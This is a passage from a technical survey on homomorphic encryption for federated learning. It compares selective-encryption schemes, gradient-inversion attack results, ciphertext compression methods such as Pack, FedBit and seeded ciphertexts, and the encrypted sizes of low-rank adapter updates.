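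An update with 10 per cent of its parameters encrypted is 6.5 times smaller than one with all of them encrypted. The method requires a one-time upload of 5.35 GB for the scores, but it saves 4.5 GB each round, so the total saving exceeds that upload by the second round.

Clients still send the unencrypted parameters however small p is, so selection alone can't reduce the size of this update by more than a factor of 16.6. The same limit applies to BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters. Jin and colleagues also report a reduction of up to about 40 times for BERT, so that figure must include other techniques that reduce the number of parameters sent.

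### The first attack tests

Jin and colleagues chose p by finding the point at which attacks on partly encrypted updates failed. Their image attack starts from a random picture and adjusts it until its gradient matches the one the client sent. They ran it ten times per setting on LeNet, a small network with 88,648 parameters, and kept the best reconstruction. Encrypting the 10 per cent of parameters with the highest scores was enough to stop the attack, whereas encrypting randomly chosen parameters began to give protection only at 42.5 per cent.

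For text, Jin and colleagues used a different attack on BERT. Encrypting the top 30 per cent of parameters protected the text better than encrypting 75 per cent at random and, by the formula above, produces an update of 2.3 GB instead of 5.2 GB. As a general rule, they recommend encrypting the top 30 per cent plus the first and last layers.

### Stronger attacks need more encryption

Three of FedML-HE's developers later took part in a broader test, *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2025). It compared four ways of choosing which parameters to encrypt: by sensitivity score, gradient size, weight size, or the product of gradient and weight. Each gradient came from a single example, which is easier to reconstruct than a large batch. The attacker knew the model and the example's correct answer, and ignored the encrypted positions.

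The table gives the smallest share of parameters that had to be encrypted to keep the quality of the reconstruction below a chosen level. LAMP and DAGER are attacks that recover text from gradients. LAMP searches for text that reproduces the gradient, and DAGER works out the words by analysing the gradient directly.

| Attack and model | Sensitivity | Gradient × weight | Gradient size | Weight size |
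|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image attack, LeNet | 30% | 20% | 20% | not reached |
| Image attack, larger network | 30% | 30% | 20% | not reached |
| LAMP, BERT | not reached | 60% | 40% | not reached |
| LAMP, GPT-2, first dataset | not reached | 50% | 10% | not reached |
| LAMP, GPT-2, second dataset | 60% | 30% | 10% | not reached |
| DAGER, GPT-2 | 0.2–0.5% | 2–4% | 1% | 0.2% |

With the sensitivity score, LeNet needed 30 per cent of its parameters encrypted in this test, three times the share in the 2023 test. The two figures are consistent because the later test used a newer attack and a different threshold, but they show that a safe value of p is safe only against the attacks already tried.

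Gradient size was the best rule overall for choosing which parameters to encrypt, but weight size worked best against DAGER, though it failed against every other attack. Gu and colleagues conclude that no rule is best in all cases. Intuition about which layers to encrypt is also unreliable. When they encrypted all the attention layers of GPT-2, which hold 23 per cent of its parameters, LAMP still recovered text with a word-overlap score of 0.71, where 1 means every word matches.

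The sensitivity score also takes a long time to compute. For BERT, the exact calculation wasn't feasible, and an approximation took 57 minutes. Based on Jin and colleagues' timings, encrypting only 30 per cent of the model would save about 80 seconds of aggregation per round, so a client would need roughly 40 rounds to make up the time spent on the approximation, although the two groups may have used different machines. The size of the gradient takes almost no extra time to compute, because the client has to compute the gradient anyway.

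These results come from ten images and, for LAMP, five sentences per dataset. Reconstruction quality also varied a lot between examples, so the average can be below the threshold even if the attacker recovered some examples well.

### The differential-privacy argument

Jin and colleagues also use differential privacy to argue mathematically for encrypting the most sensitive parameters. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change what an observer sees. A method has ε-differential privacy if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

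A client can achieve this by adding random noise to its update. If one record can change parameter i by at most Δ_i, and the noise has scale b, the privacy loss from that parameter is Δ_i / b. The losses from all parameters add up to J. An encrypted parameter causes no privacy loss, since the server can't read it.

Encrypting a random fraction p therefore reduces the total to (1 − p)J. If the Δ_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, encrypting the largest ones reduces it further. The remaining parameters then have values between 0 and 1 − p, so there are fewer of them and their average is lower by the same factor. The total becomes

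(1 − p)² × J

At p = 10 per cent, this is 0.81J, compared with 0.9J for a random choice. At 30 per cent, it is 0.49J, compared with 0.7J.

The first assumption, that sensitivities are evenly spread, conflicts with Jin and colleagues' own map of LeNet, where many parameters have very little sensitivity. The uneven spread helps their case. If the sensitivities followed an exponential distribution, for example, encrypting the top 10 per cent would leave 0.67J instead of 0.81J.

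A more serious problem is that the two kinds of sensitivity differ. Δ_i is the largest change that any single record could cause in any possible dataset, while the score used to build the mask is an average response on the clients' actual data. The mask would therefore leave a low-scoring parameter unencrypted even though it can change a great deal for one unusual patient.

The argument also requires noise on every unencrypted parameter, but FedML-HE makes noise optional. If the clients add none, b is zero and the guarantee disappears, whatever p is. Adding noise gives up one of the main advantages of homomorphic encryption, which is that it barely affects the model's accuracy.

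For LeNet, with 88,648 parameters and evenly spread sensitivities, J is about 44,300 / b. Encrypting the most sensitive 10 per cent lowers it to 35,900 / b. An ε of 1 would then require a noise scale b of 35,900, although no record can change any parameter by more than 1. Better ways of adding up the privacy loss would reduce this figure, but each further round of training would increase it. The formula supports encrypting sensitive parameters rather than random ones, but it doesn't show that a partly encrypted update is private.

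### Why different choices enlarge the encrypted part

FedML-HE uses the same mask for every client. If clients choose their own masks, the encrypted part of the sum grows, because adding a plain value to an encrypted one gives an encrypted result. In the example with four parameters, if one client encrypted the first and third and the other encrypted the third and fourth, three of the four sums would be encrypted instead of two.

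If K clients each chose a fraction p at random, the union of their choices would cover

1 − (1 − p)^K

of the model. With p = 10 per cent, that is 65 per cent for ten clients and more than 99 per cent for fifty. Real choices overlap more than random ones, but clients with different data do choose differently. *SelectiveShield* (2025), another selective-encryption system, starts from the same problem.

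MaskCrypt, a 2024 system by Chenghao Hu and Baochun Li, lets each client propose a mask and then has every client encrypt the union of those masks. As a result, a slow phone has to encrypt as many parameters as a fast server.

Low-rank adapters make the problem worse because the change to the model is the product of the adapter's two matrices, BA, and each entry of A affects a whole column of that product. For a weight matrix with 3,200 rows, encrypting one entry of A makes 3,200 values of the product encrypted.

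### How SHE-LoRA negotiates a common subset

Liu and colleagues designed SHE-LoRA for adapters and for clients with unequal hardware. They encrypt only whole columns of A and send B unencrypted. Encrypting a second entry in the same column doesn't affect any more of the product, so a column is the natural unit. They protect A because it acts directly on the user's data. SHE-LoRA works in four steps:

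1. *Scoring.* A client scores column j by adding up the absolute values of its weights and multiplying the total by the size of the j-th input feature. This takes one forward pass through the model and no gradients.
2. *Negotiation.* Each client has a budget, the share of columns it can afford to encrypt. It sends the server its preferred columns and their scores under order-preserving encryption, which lets the server compare values without reading them. The server then chooses a common set.
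3. *Encryption.* Clients move the chosen columns to one end of the matrix, so that they lie next to each other, and encrypt them in blocks with CKKS.
4. *Aggregation.* The server combines the encrypted and unencrypted columns separately. Each client decrypts its part of the result and converts it back into an adapter of its own rank.

The common set is only as large as the largest number of columns any one client can encrypt. Suppose three clients can each encrypt two columns and prefer columns 3 and 7, 3 and 9, and 5 and 7. The union has four columns, but the server might choose just 3 and 7, which protects both of the columns the first client wanted and one of the two that each of the others wanted.

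The server makes this choice by combining columns that many clients selected, columns with high scores, and columns that clients with a given budget prioritize. It searches for the mix that gives the worst-off client the best result, based on the share of that client's columns that are protected and the share of its total score left exposed. It starts with the smallest budget and adds columns for larger ones, so each client's set includes every column in the sets for smaller budgets.

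For a 30-billion-parameter model with 1 per cent of columns encrypted, negotiating takes about 270 bytes of traffic per layer, much less than FedML-HE's full-size upload of encrypted scores. In a 50-round test, the ranking of the columns hardly changed, so clients wouldn't need to renegotiate often.

### How much of SHE-LoRA's saving comes from selection

In the first version of the SHE-LoRA paper, from 2025, SHE-LoRA encrypted 59 times as fast as a Paillier-based version of MaskCrypt on OpenLLaMA-3B. Since both systems encrypted the same share of the adapter parameters, most of the gain came from CKKS and packing, and very little from a better choice of which parameters to encrypt.

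The February 2026 version adds a comparison on the same model. It includes full encryption of the adapters with CKKS and uses 50 clients with budgets of 0.125 to 0.5 per cent. The figures below are per client per round, and the traffic figures are approximate.

| | Full encryption | MaskCrypt | SHE-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption time | 311–653 s | 1.6–105 s | about 0.6 s |
| Traffic | 18.5 GB | 3 GB | 54 MB |

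MaskCrypt's traffic is 16 per cent of the traffic under full encryption. The 50 budgets add up to only 9.4 per cent, so clients' different choices of columns can't explain all of it, even if no two clients picked the same one. The rest could come from spreading encrypted positions across the product BA, or from leaving places in the ciphertexts empty.

Full encryption also looks inefficient here. The clients' adapters had rank 8, 16 or 32, so some had four times as many parameters as others, yet every client had the same traffic. Even rank-32 adapters on every weight matrix of OpenLLaMA-3B would total about 51 million parameters, which would fit into 3.3 GB of fully packed ciphertexts. Packing therefore probably explains part of the saving in this version too.

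The negotiation appears to stop the encrypted part from growing as more clients take part. In a test with 0.5 per cent of the parameters encrypted, traffic stayed at 93.4 MB per client with either 100 or 2,000 clients.

### Does anything protect the unencrypted part?

An attacker can learn something from the unencrypted parameters without solving the problem that protects the ciphertexts, which cryptographers have studied for years. It only needs a better attack than those the defenders tested, and it can store today's updates until one appears. Ahmed and colleagues therefore object that selective encryption "does not fully guarantee the privacy of the clients". *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) similarly criticizes existing studies as "almost entirely empirical".

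Liu and colleagues replied with a proof and with tests that attacked SHE-LoRA using DAGER. With 0.125 per cent encrypted, the smallest share in their main tests, the attack recovered nothing. When they lowered the share to 0.03 per cent and used batches of four film-review sentences, the attack scored 0.7 out of 100 against SHE-LoRA, 89 against MaskCrypt with the same amount of encrypted data, and 95 with no protection.

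A typical adapter matrix in OpenLLaMA-3B has 3,200 columns, so 0.03 per cent is about one column. Encrypting it can hardly hide the other 3,199. Liu and colleagues attribute the result partly to rearranging the columns, which disrupts a check that DAGER relies on. An attack designed for rearranged columns might do better.

DAGER is also relatively easy to stop. In Gu and colleagues' tests, encrypting 0.2 to 4 per cent of GPT-2 was enough, depending on the selection rule, while stopping LAMP required at least 10 per cent. SHE-LoRA's reconstruction tests don't include LAMP, so they are little evidence that encrypting 0.125 per cent would stop it.

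*The proof.* Liu and colleagues adapt a result from *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* that puts a lower limit on the error of any reconstruction:

error ≥ d² / (n × (1 − γ) × G / s² + λ)

Here d is the number of values in the private data, n is the number of columns and γ is the encrypted share. G measures how strongly the most revealing unencrypted gradient value responds to the data, and λ depends on what the attacker already knows. The term s² is the variance of the noise that rearranging the columns supposedly adds. Encrypting the most sensitive columns lowers G, which raises the minimum error.

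The limit improves on attack tests alone because it applies to any method of reconstruction. But it depends heavily on s². Rearranging columns leaves every value intact, so an attacker who works out the order can undo it, which reduces both s² and the guaranteed error to zero. The proof also assumes a random shuffle of all the columns, while the method only needs to move the selected ones to one end.

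A client with sensitive records therefore chooses p by judging what future attacks might recover. Larger batches make that judgement easier, since DAGER recovered nothing from batches of 16 on a second set of film reviews, even without encryption.

### Encrypting everything in smaller ciphertexts

Selective encryption saves the most when ciphertexts are large. The next table applies the formula to an update with 6.74 billion parameters sent over the 15.6 MB per second transatlantic connection. Unencrypted parameters take 16 bits each.

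| Method | Share encrypted | Upload | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKKS slots | 100% | 431 GB | 7.7 hours |
| CKKS slots | 30% | 139 GB | 2.5 hours |
| CKKS slots | 10% | 55 GB | 59 minutes |
| Packed Paillier | 100% | 34.5 GB | 37 minutes |

Encrypting every parameter with packed Paillier needs less traffic than encrypting a tenth of them with CKKS, but a client would spend about a day encrypting. Lattice-based schemes can also use less space. Coefficient encoding with one machine word per coefficient reduces each parameter from 64 bytes to 16, which makes a fully encrypted update 108 GB. Encrypting only 10 per cent of the parameters would then reduce the upload by a factor of 4.7, compared with 7.8 at 64 bytes per parameter.

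## Making lattice ciphertexts smaller, 2024 to 2026

Clients that encrypt every parameter can still reduce the 64 bytes that CKKS typically uses for each one. They can shorten the modulus Q, put several parameters into each coefficient, or send only one of the two polynomials in a ciphertext.

### A shorter modulus in Pack

Pack, by Zuo and colleagues, cuts Q from 200 to 60 bits and leaves N at 8,192, because N doesn't affect the size per parameter.

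Pack lowers the scale from 2^40 to 2^19 because the scale has to fit inside the modulus. According to the lecture slides *intro to CKKS*, the precision of basic operations is the length of the scale in bits minus 10 to 15 bits of noise. That leaves Pack with 4 to 9 bits of precision instead of 25 to 30.

Training failed at this precision, so Pack adds three steps:

1. *Error correction.* The client estimates the error in each decrypted average as a × (its own weight) + b × (the decrypted average) + c. It can't see the true average, so it fits a, b and c in advance on random numbers.
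2. *Weight freezing.* If the corrected average differs from the client's own weight by more than a threshold, the client keeps its own weight. With a threshold of 0.01, a client whose weight is 0.120 accepts an average of 0.126 but rejects 0.150.
3. *Precise rounds.* In every twentieth round, the clients return to the 200-bit modulus and skip the other two steps. Freezing discards information from other clients, and the precise round brings the models back together.

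The threshold is about 0.01, which is three standard deviations above the mean difference between clients' weights and the average in an unencrypted training run. The mean difference was 0.0025, and the standard deviation was 0.0023. Zuo and colleagues doubled the threshold for clients with dissimilar data and lowered it as training went on. Without precise rounds, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points when clients had dissimilar data. Without either error correction or freezing, training failed.

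### Most of the error is a constant factor

Error correction with a simple linear formula reduced the mean error from 0.1109 to 0.0041. Such a formula can't remove random noise, so most of the original error must have followed a pattern.

In an earlier test, Zuo and colleagues averaged pairs of random numbers between −1 and 1. If the correction test did the same, the uncorrected errors match a third of the true average almost exactly:

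| | Mean | Standard deviation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected error | 0.1109 | 0.0785 | 0.3348 |
| One third of the true average (calculated) | 0.1111 | 0.0786 | 0.3333 |
| Corrected error | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | 0.0428 |

Rescaling is a likely cause of the error. It divides the ciphertext by a prime, and some software then resets the recorded scale to its old value. *intro to CKKS* describes this shortcut, which works only if the prime is close to the scale. One of the few 20-bit primes that suit N = 8,192 is 786,433. Dividing by it instead of by 2^19, or 524,288, makes every result a third too small. If this happened, multiplying the decrypted values by 1.5 would have fixed most of the error.

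The server has to rescale only because it applies the averaging weights itself. If the clients apply them instead, 40 clients with values between −1 and 1 can use a scale of 2^30 and a 37-bit modulus. Each parameter then takes 18.5 bytes in each direction, if the software packs the bits tightly. The typical error in the sum is about two millionths. Pack uses roughly 30 bytes per parameter for uploads and 15 for downloads, so having the clients apply the weights would reduce total traffic and avoid the three extra steps.

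### What Pack saved

Pack reduced traffic by a factor of 3.1, from 17.3 times the unencrypted amount to 5.6 times. The table shows totals for 40 clients in one round of training the image model ResNet-18. The last row is a recalculation.

| | Upload | Download | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKKS | 34.0 GB | 25.6 GB | 59.6 GB |
| Pack | 12.6 GB | 6.4 GB | 19.0 GB |
| BatchCrypt, as reported | 2.9 GB | 116.0 GB | 118.9 GB |
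| BatchCrypt, downloading only the sum | 2.9 GB | 2.9 GB | 5.8 GB |

BatchCrypt's reported download is exactly 40 times its upload, as if every client had received all 40 encrypted updates. The server only needs to send their sum, which is as large as a single update. With that correction, BatchCrypt's packed Paillier needs less than a third of Pack's traffic. But Pack is faster, taking a total of 426 seconds for encryption, decryption and aggregation, compared with 2,433 for BatchCrypt and 506 for ordinary CKKS.

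The extra steps, error correction and freezing, took only 2.1 per cent of a client's computing time with one pass over the data per round, and 1.6 per cent with five. At 5 MB per second, a client would spend 97 of the 109 seconds in a round sending and receiving data.

### Why accuracy rose

Pack was also more accurate than training without encryption. These results are for 100 rounds in which all clients had similar data:

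| Images and clients per round | Unencrypted | CKKS | Pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, 20 of 50 | 88.0% | 88.2% | 89.0% |
| FashionMNIST, 40 of 200 | 84.2% | 82.1% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 of 50 | 82.3% | 82.1% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40 of 200 | 65.1% | 64.9% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 of 50 | 51.0% | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 40 of 200 | 33.4% | 32.2% | 40.6% |

The average gain over CKKS was 5.5 percentage points, or 2.5 when the clients had dissimilar data. The gain can't be due to encryption, because ordinary CKKS did about as well as no encryption.

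Freezing may be the reason, because clients keep more of their own weights between precise rounds, which resembles training for longer before averaging. McMahan and colleagues had found that longer local training reduces the number of rounds needed. The gains were largest with 200 clients, where each client had less data and the unencrypted model was furthest behind after 100 rounds. Pack may therefore have sped up training without improving the model that clients would eventually get. Testing freezing without encryption could settle this, but Zuo and colleagues tested the components only in the encrypted system.

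They also prove that Pack converges at the same rate as federated averaging. But the bound has no term for encryption error, so it doesn't show how much error the training can tolerate.

### Several parameters in one coefficient

*FedBit* (Meng and Lyu, 2025) packs several quantised parameters into each BFV coefficient. The method is similar to BatchCrypt's, but each coefficient is much shorter than a Paillier plaintext.

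In their example, three clients each pack two 8-bit weights. Each weight gets a 10-bit field, with two spare bits for the sum. A client multiplies the second weight by 2^10, or 1,024, and adds the first:

| | Second weight (upper 10 bits) | First weight (lower 10 bits) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 111 | 63 | 113,727 |
| Client 2 | 240 | 216 | 245,976 |
| Client 3 | 9 | 0 | 9,216 |
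| Sum | 360 | 279 | 368,919 |

After decryption, a client divides 368,919 by 1,024 and gets 360 with a remainder of 279. Dividing both by three gives the averages, 120 and 93.

For K clients, weights of β bits and δ spare bits, a sum stays within its field if

K × (2^β − 1) < 2^(β + δ)

Two spare bits are enough for four clients, three for eight, and ten for 1,024. The whole packed sum must also stay below the plaintext modulus t.

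Meng and Lyu used three spare bits per weight and a t of just over 31 bits. A 12-bit weight then needs 15 bits, so two fit into a coefficient. An 8-bit weight needs 11 bits, and three would need 33, so still only two fit. Reducing weights from 12 bits to 8 would therefore lower accuracy without reducing traffic. Three 6-bit weights do fit, because each needs only 9 bits.

### FedBit's traffic and accuracy

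FedBit's headline reduction in traffic, 60.7 per cent, is an average over three datasets and three other systems. The table gives one client's uploads and downloads per round:

| | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKKS | 8.68 MB | 1,527 MB | 1,533 MB |
| BatchCrypt | 32.27 MB | 3,044 MB | 3,044 MB |
| Pack | 2.78 MB | 487 MB | 489 MB |
| FedBit | 2.7 MB | 357 MB | 358 MB |

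On CIFAR-10, FedBit needs 77 per cent less traffic than CKKS and 27 per cent less than Pack. On FashionMNIST, it needs only 3 per cent less than Pack. The BatchCrypt figures match those in Zuo and colleagues' test, including the inflated download figure. With the correct figure, BatchCrypt would need about 150 MB on CIFAR-10, less than half as much as FedBit.

Meng and Lyu say they trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, but that model usually has only about 270,000 parameters. Their traffic fits ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, at 16 bytes per parameter in each direction. With two polynomials and two machine words per coefficient, a ciphertext takes 32 bytes for each coefficient position, which holds two parameters.

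FedBit reached 80.72 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.8 for Pack and 65.1 for CKKS. Meng and Lyu attribute this mainly to 12-bit quantisation, which they say prevents overfitting, but in their own tests accuracy generally rose with the number of bits. They tested FedBit with 10 clients, while the Pack and CKKS results come from a test with 50, so each FedBit client had more data to train on.

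### What the FPGA speeds up

FedBit also runs encryption and decryption on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip. For each ciphertext, the client's computer generates a random polynomial a and noise e, and the chip computes a × s + e in advance. Once the update is ready, the chip only scales the packed weights and adds them to that result.

Meng and Lyu call the precomputed values reusable, but reusing them in two ciphertexts would be unsafe because the server could subtract one ciphertext from the other, cancelling a × s + e and revealing the difference between the messages.

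Meng and Lyu encrypted the small FashionMNIST model in 3.2 milliseconds, which they report as 894 times faster than CKKS. However, the CKKS time they use, 2.9 seconds, appears to be Zuo and colleagues' total for 40 clients. If so, CKKS takes 72 milliseconds per client, and the speed-up is about 22.

Their comparison with FedBit on an ordinary processor gives a similar result. For CIFAR-10, the chip cut encryption from about 11 seconds to 0.42, a factor of about 27. The whole round only fell from 21.3 to 9.3 seconds, because training and other work took as long as before. Sending and receiving 357 MB over the 15.6 MB per second transatlantic connection would add 23 seconds, with or without the chip.

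### Replacing a polynomial with a seed

A short seed can replace the random polynomial a in each ciphertext, as it can in keys. A client that encrypts with the secret key can halve its upload by sending the seed instead of a, which the server then regenerates from the seed.

Microsoft's *7 Serialization*, an example program for the encryption library SEAL, demonstrates the method. It reduces the upload for the 256 KiB ciphertext from earlier examples to just over 128 KiB. An update with 6.74 billion parameters in CKKS slots shrinks from 431 GB to about 216 GB.

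Both polynomials in a public-key ciphertext depend on random values that the client has to keep secret, so the client can't safely shrink the ciphertext by publishing a seed in place of either one.

Clients that share a secret key must use different seeds. Otherwise, the server could subtract one client's ciphertext from another's and learn the difference between their updates, apart from a little noise. Only clients with separate keys can use the same *a*, as in the protocol of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues.

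The encrypted sum has no seed of its own. Its random polynomial is a₁ + a₂ + …, which the server can't choose in advance, as *Downlink (T)FHE ciphertexts compression* (Bondarchuk, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) explains. For simple addition, the server could forward all K seeds and let each client regenerate the polynomials and add them. That would halve the download, but each client would have to generate K times as many polynomials. It wouldn't work if the server had multiplied encrypted values.

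The software also has to support seeds. In *Information conflict with SEAL regarding size of ciphertext under different key mode* (ZiyueXu77, 2023), a user quotes a tutorial for TenSEAL, the library that Pack uses, as saying that encrypting with the secret key doesn't change the ciphertext's size. FedBit's clients hold the secret key but send the second polynomial in full, so seeds would cut their CIFAR-10 uploads from about 178 MB to 89 MB.

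### Shortening the modulus before the download

The server can shrink the sum by dividing all its coefficients, and Q, by the same number. This needs no key. In the earlier example with Q = 10,000 and a scale of 100, the encrypted sum was c₀ = 209 + 348x and c₁ = 269 + 221x. Dividing by 10 and rounding gives

c₀ = 21 + 35x and c₁ = 27 + 22x

with Q = 1,000 and a scale of 10. With the secret s = 1 − x, c₁ × s is 49 − 5x. Adding c₀ gives 70 + 30x, and dividing by 10 gives the correct sums, 7 and 3. Every coefficient is now one digit shorter.

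Another SEAL example, Microsoft's *3 Levels*, uses N = 8,192 and five primes, one of which is used only for keys. A new ciphertext therefore has four primes and takes up 512 KiB if each coefficient is stored as one machine word per prime. If the server drops three of those primes before sending the result, the download is 128 KiB. Dropping primes saves less when the server only adds ciphertexts, because the clients can choose a short modulus from the start.

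General-purpose compression can remove the empty bytes that short primes leave in SEAL's 64-bit words. Microsoft says this can save 50 to 60 per cent of the space when the primes are small.

The server can also drop low-order bits without changing the modulus. Bondarchuk and colleagues calculated how many it can drop in TFHE, a lattice-based scheme for values of a few bits. In a ciphertext of 551 numbers with 32 bits each, the server can drop 19 bits from every number, and decryption fails with probability at most 2^−40. Dropping a twentieth bit would break this guarantee, because up to 551 rounding errors accumulate during decryption. By combining such methods, they reduced the expansion factor for downloads to below 10 when the server sends many results together.

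### How far packing can go

Putting more parameters into each coefficient requires a longer Q, so the saving levels off. The figures in the table come from the noise formulas in earlier sections, with five clients, N = 4,096 and FedBit's 15-bit fields, assuming that the software packs the bits tightly.

| Parameters per coefficient | Public-key BFV: log Q | Bytes per parameter | Secret key and seed: log Q | Bytes per parameter |
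|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 9.0 | 23 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 61 | 7.6 | 38 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 91 | 7.6 | 53 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 121 | 7.6 | 68 | 2.1 |

In the public-key columns, packing more than two parameters saves almost nothing because Q has to exceed t². (The last row also needs a larger ring for 128-bit security.)

The other columns combine three improvements. The seed replaces one polynomial, and secret-key encryption adds much less noise. The client also avoids the t² requirement by multiplying its message by Q/t before rounding, instead of rounding Q/t first. Q then needs only about eight bits more than the plaintext. Bondarchuk and colleagues give the expansion factor for seeded uploads as log Q / log t, which is 38/30, or 1.27, for two parameters per coefficient. It approaches 1 as the plaintext gets longer, but a 15-bit field takes 1.875 bytes even without encryption.

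### Schemes with expansion close to 1

Downloads can't use a single seed, but several secret keys can share one random polynomial. With r keys, a ciphertext has r + 1 polynomials, r of which carry values. The overhead factor from the random polynomial is 2 with one key, 1.5 with two and 1.11 with nine. The server can still add these ciphertexts, and the sum is no larger than one of them.

Gentry and Halevi (2019) build on this idea in *Compressible FHE with Applications to PIR*, showing that an additive lattice scheme can bring the expansion factor as close to 1 as its designer wants. For example, keeping the overhead from 10 bits of noise to about 1 per cent requires a modulus of about 1,000 bits, which requires N = 65,536 at 128-bit security. One polynomial would then hold about 4.3 million 15-bit fields, which is wasteful only for a small model.

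The practical version has an expansion factor of 2.25. Gentry and Halevi designed it for private information retrieval, in which a user fetches a database record without revealing which one. It needs fewer than 1.8 multiplications of 50- to 60-bit numbers per database byte, and they expect it to be faster than encrypting the whole database with AES. They describe Damgård–Jurik, the older scheme with expansion close to 1, as "rather slow", and it isn't safe against quantum computers.

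Brakerski, Döttling and colleagues, in *Leveraging Linear Decryption*, compress results after the server has finished computing. The server first uses a special key to move many results into one large ciphertext. It then adds a common offset, chosen so that no value lies close to a rounding boundary, and keeps only one bit for each encrypted bit. A message of ℓ bits takes up

(n + 1) × log q + ℓ bits

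where n is the length of the shared random part. With n = 2,048 and a 50-bit q, the overhead is 102,450 bits. The expansion factor is 1.10 for a million bits and 1.01 for ten million.

The server can't add ciphertexts after this step unless it first bootstraps them, so the method suits downloads but not uploads. It also requires more computation than sending the sum, because the server has to convert every result under encryption. Gentry and Halevi describe it as more general than their own scheme but less efficient in practice.

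### The size of the update itself

The next table compares uploads for a model with 6.74 billion parameters over the 15.6 MB per second transatlantic connection. The Pack and FedBit rows are extrapolated from measured rates, and the seeded rows are calculations.

| Method | Bytes per parameter | Upload | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKKS slots, two machine words | 64 | 431 GB | 7.7 hours |
| Pack | 30 | 204 GB | 3.6 hours |
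| FedBit | 16 | 108 GB | 1.9 hours |
| FedBit with seeds | 8 | 54 GB | 58 minutes |
| Two 15-bit fields, 38-bit modulus, seeds | 2.4 | 16 GB | 17 minutes |
| Unencrypted 12-bit values | 1.5 | 10 GB | 11 minutes |

Better encryption can bring the upload close to the size in the last row, but not below it. If the 12-bit values are unpredictable, 6.74 billion of them contain 10 GB of information, and the client has to send all of it. The sum needs a few more bits per value, so the download is slightly larger.

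If some values are more common than others, a client that doesn't encrypt can give the common ones shorter codes and send fewer than 12 bits per value on average. An encrypted update can't use such codes, because the server has to add fields of equal length at matching positions. Compressing the update after encryption doesn't help either, because a ciphertext looks like random data.

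## Sending fewer parameters, 2025 to 2026

At 12 bits per value, an update with 6.74 billion values takes up at least 10 GB, however efficient the encryption is. A client can get below that only by sending fewer values, which it can do by training a low-rank adapter or a single layer, or by compressing its weights. The encryption overhead then depends on the number of values sent, and only indirectly on the model's size.

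### The size of an encrypted adapter

Suppose a client fine-tunes a language model with 6.74 billion parameters and 32 layers, and adds rank-8 adapters to two 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrices in each layer. Each adapter has 65,536 values, split between a matrix A with 8 rows and a matrix B with 8 columns. The whole update has

32 × 2 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 values.

With 4,096 values per ciphertext, the adapters fill 1,024 ciphertexts of 256 KiB each, or 256 MiB in total. All 6.74 billion parameters would need about 400 GiB. At 15.6 MB per second across the Atlantic, the client can send the encrypted adapters in 17 seconds, while the full model would take 7.7 hours. Each encrypted value takes up the same amount of space in both cases. At 16 bits per value, the unencrypted adapters take up 8 MiB, so encryption still makes them 32 times as large.

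For a matrix with d rows and d columns, a rank-r adapter has 2rd values instead of d². The upload therefore doubles when the rank doubles. It also depends heavily on which matrices get an adapter. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) calculates sizes for LLaMA-2-13B at rank 32 and 16 bits per value. Adapters on two attention matrices per layer take up 50 MiB, and adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices take up 238.7 MiB. In *Concordia* (2026), clients send 33 million adapter parameters for Qwen3-4B, almost eight times as many as in the example above, although the model is smaller. (That number matches rank 16 on all seven weight matrices in each layer.)

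The table converts these adapters into ciphertexts of 4,096 values:

| Model | Rank | Matrices with adapters | Parameters sent | Ciphertexts | Encrypted size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.74 billion parameters | 8 | two per layer | 4.2 million | 1,024 | 256 MiB |
| 6.74 billion parameters | 32 | two per layer | 16.8 million | 4,096 | 1 GiB |
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | all | 33.0 million | 8,064 | 2.0 GiB |
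| LLaMA-2-13B | 32 | two per layer | 26.2 million | 6,400 | 1.6 GiB |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 32 | all | 125.2 million | 30,560 | 7.5 GiB |

In *FedShield-LLM*, Mia and Amini (2025) encrypted rank-32 adapters for two sizes of Llama 2. They report a client needs about 15 seconds to encrypt an update and less than a second to decrypt the result. They give 30 million parameters as an example. At their settings, which allow several multiplications, that many values fill 3,663 ciphertexts, which take up 2.7 to 3.8 GB depending on how compactly the software stores them, compared with 120 MB unencrypted.

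In Mia and Amini's system, clients set the smallest 20 to 50 per cent of the values to zero before encrypting. The ciphertexts stay the same size, because a zero takes up a slot like any other value, so this does not produce the reduction in traffic that Mia and Amini expect. To save traffic, all the clients would have to leave out the same positions. The server also has the private key, which it uses to test the combined model and could use to read a single client's update.

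Clients can reduce the encrypted part further by encrypting only some columns of the adapter, as Liu and colleagues do.

The rank also affects computing time if the server trains the adapters under encryption. *Felid* (2026), a system for fine-tuning on encrypted data, multiplies the inputs by A using one multiplication of two ciphertexts per input ciphertext per unit of rank. A rank-8 adapter therefore needs four times as many of these multiplications as a rank-2 adapter.

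### Averaging two matrices

An adapter changes the model by the product BA. If the server averages the clients' B matrices and A matrices separately, it doesn't get the average of their products. Suppose each matrix is a single number. One client has B = 1 and A = 3, and another has B = 3 and A = 1, so each adapter adds 3 to the weight. Both averages are 2, so the combined adapter adds 4 instead of 3.

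Without encryption, the server can compute every client's product first, or stack the clients' matrices and compress the result. Neither is practical if the server can only add ciphertexts. The clients could compute the products and encrypt those, but each product has as many values as the original weight matrix, 16.8 million in the example.

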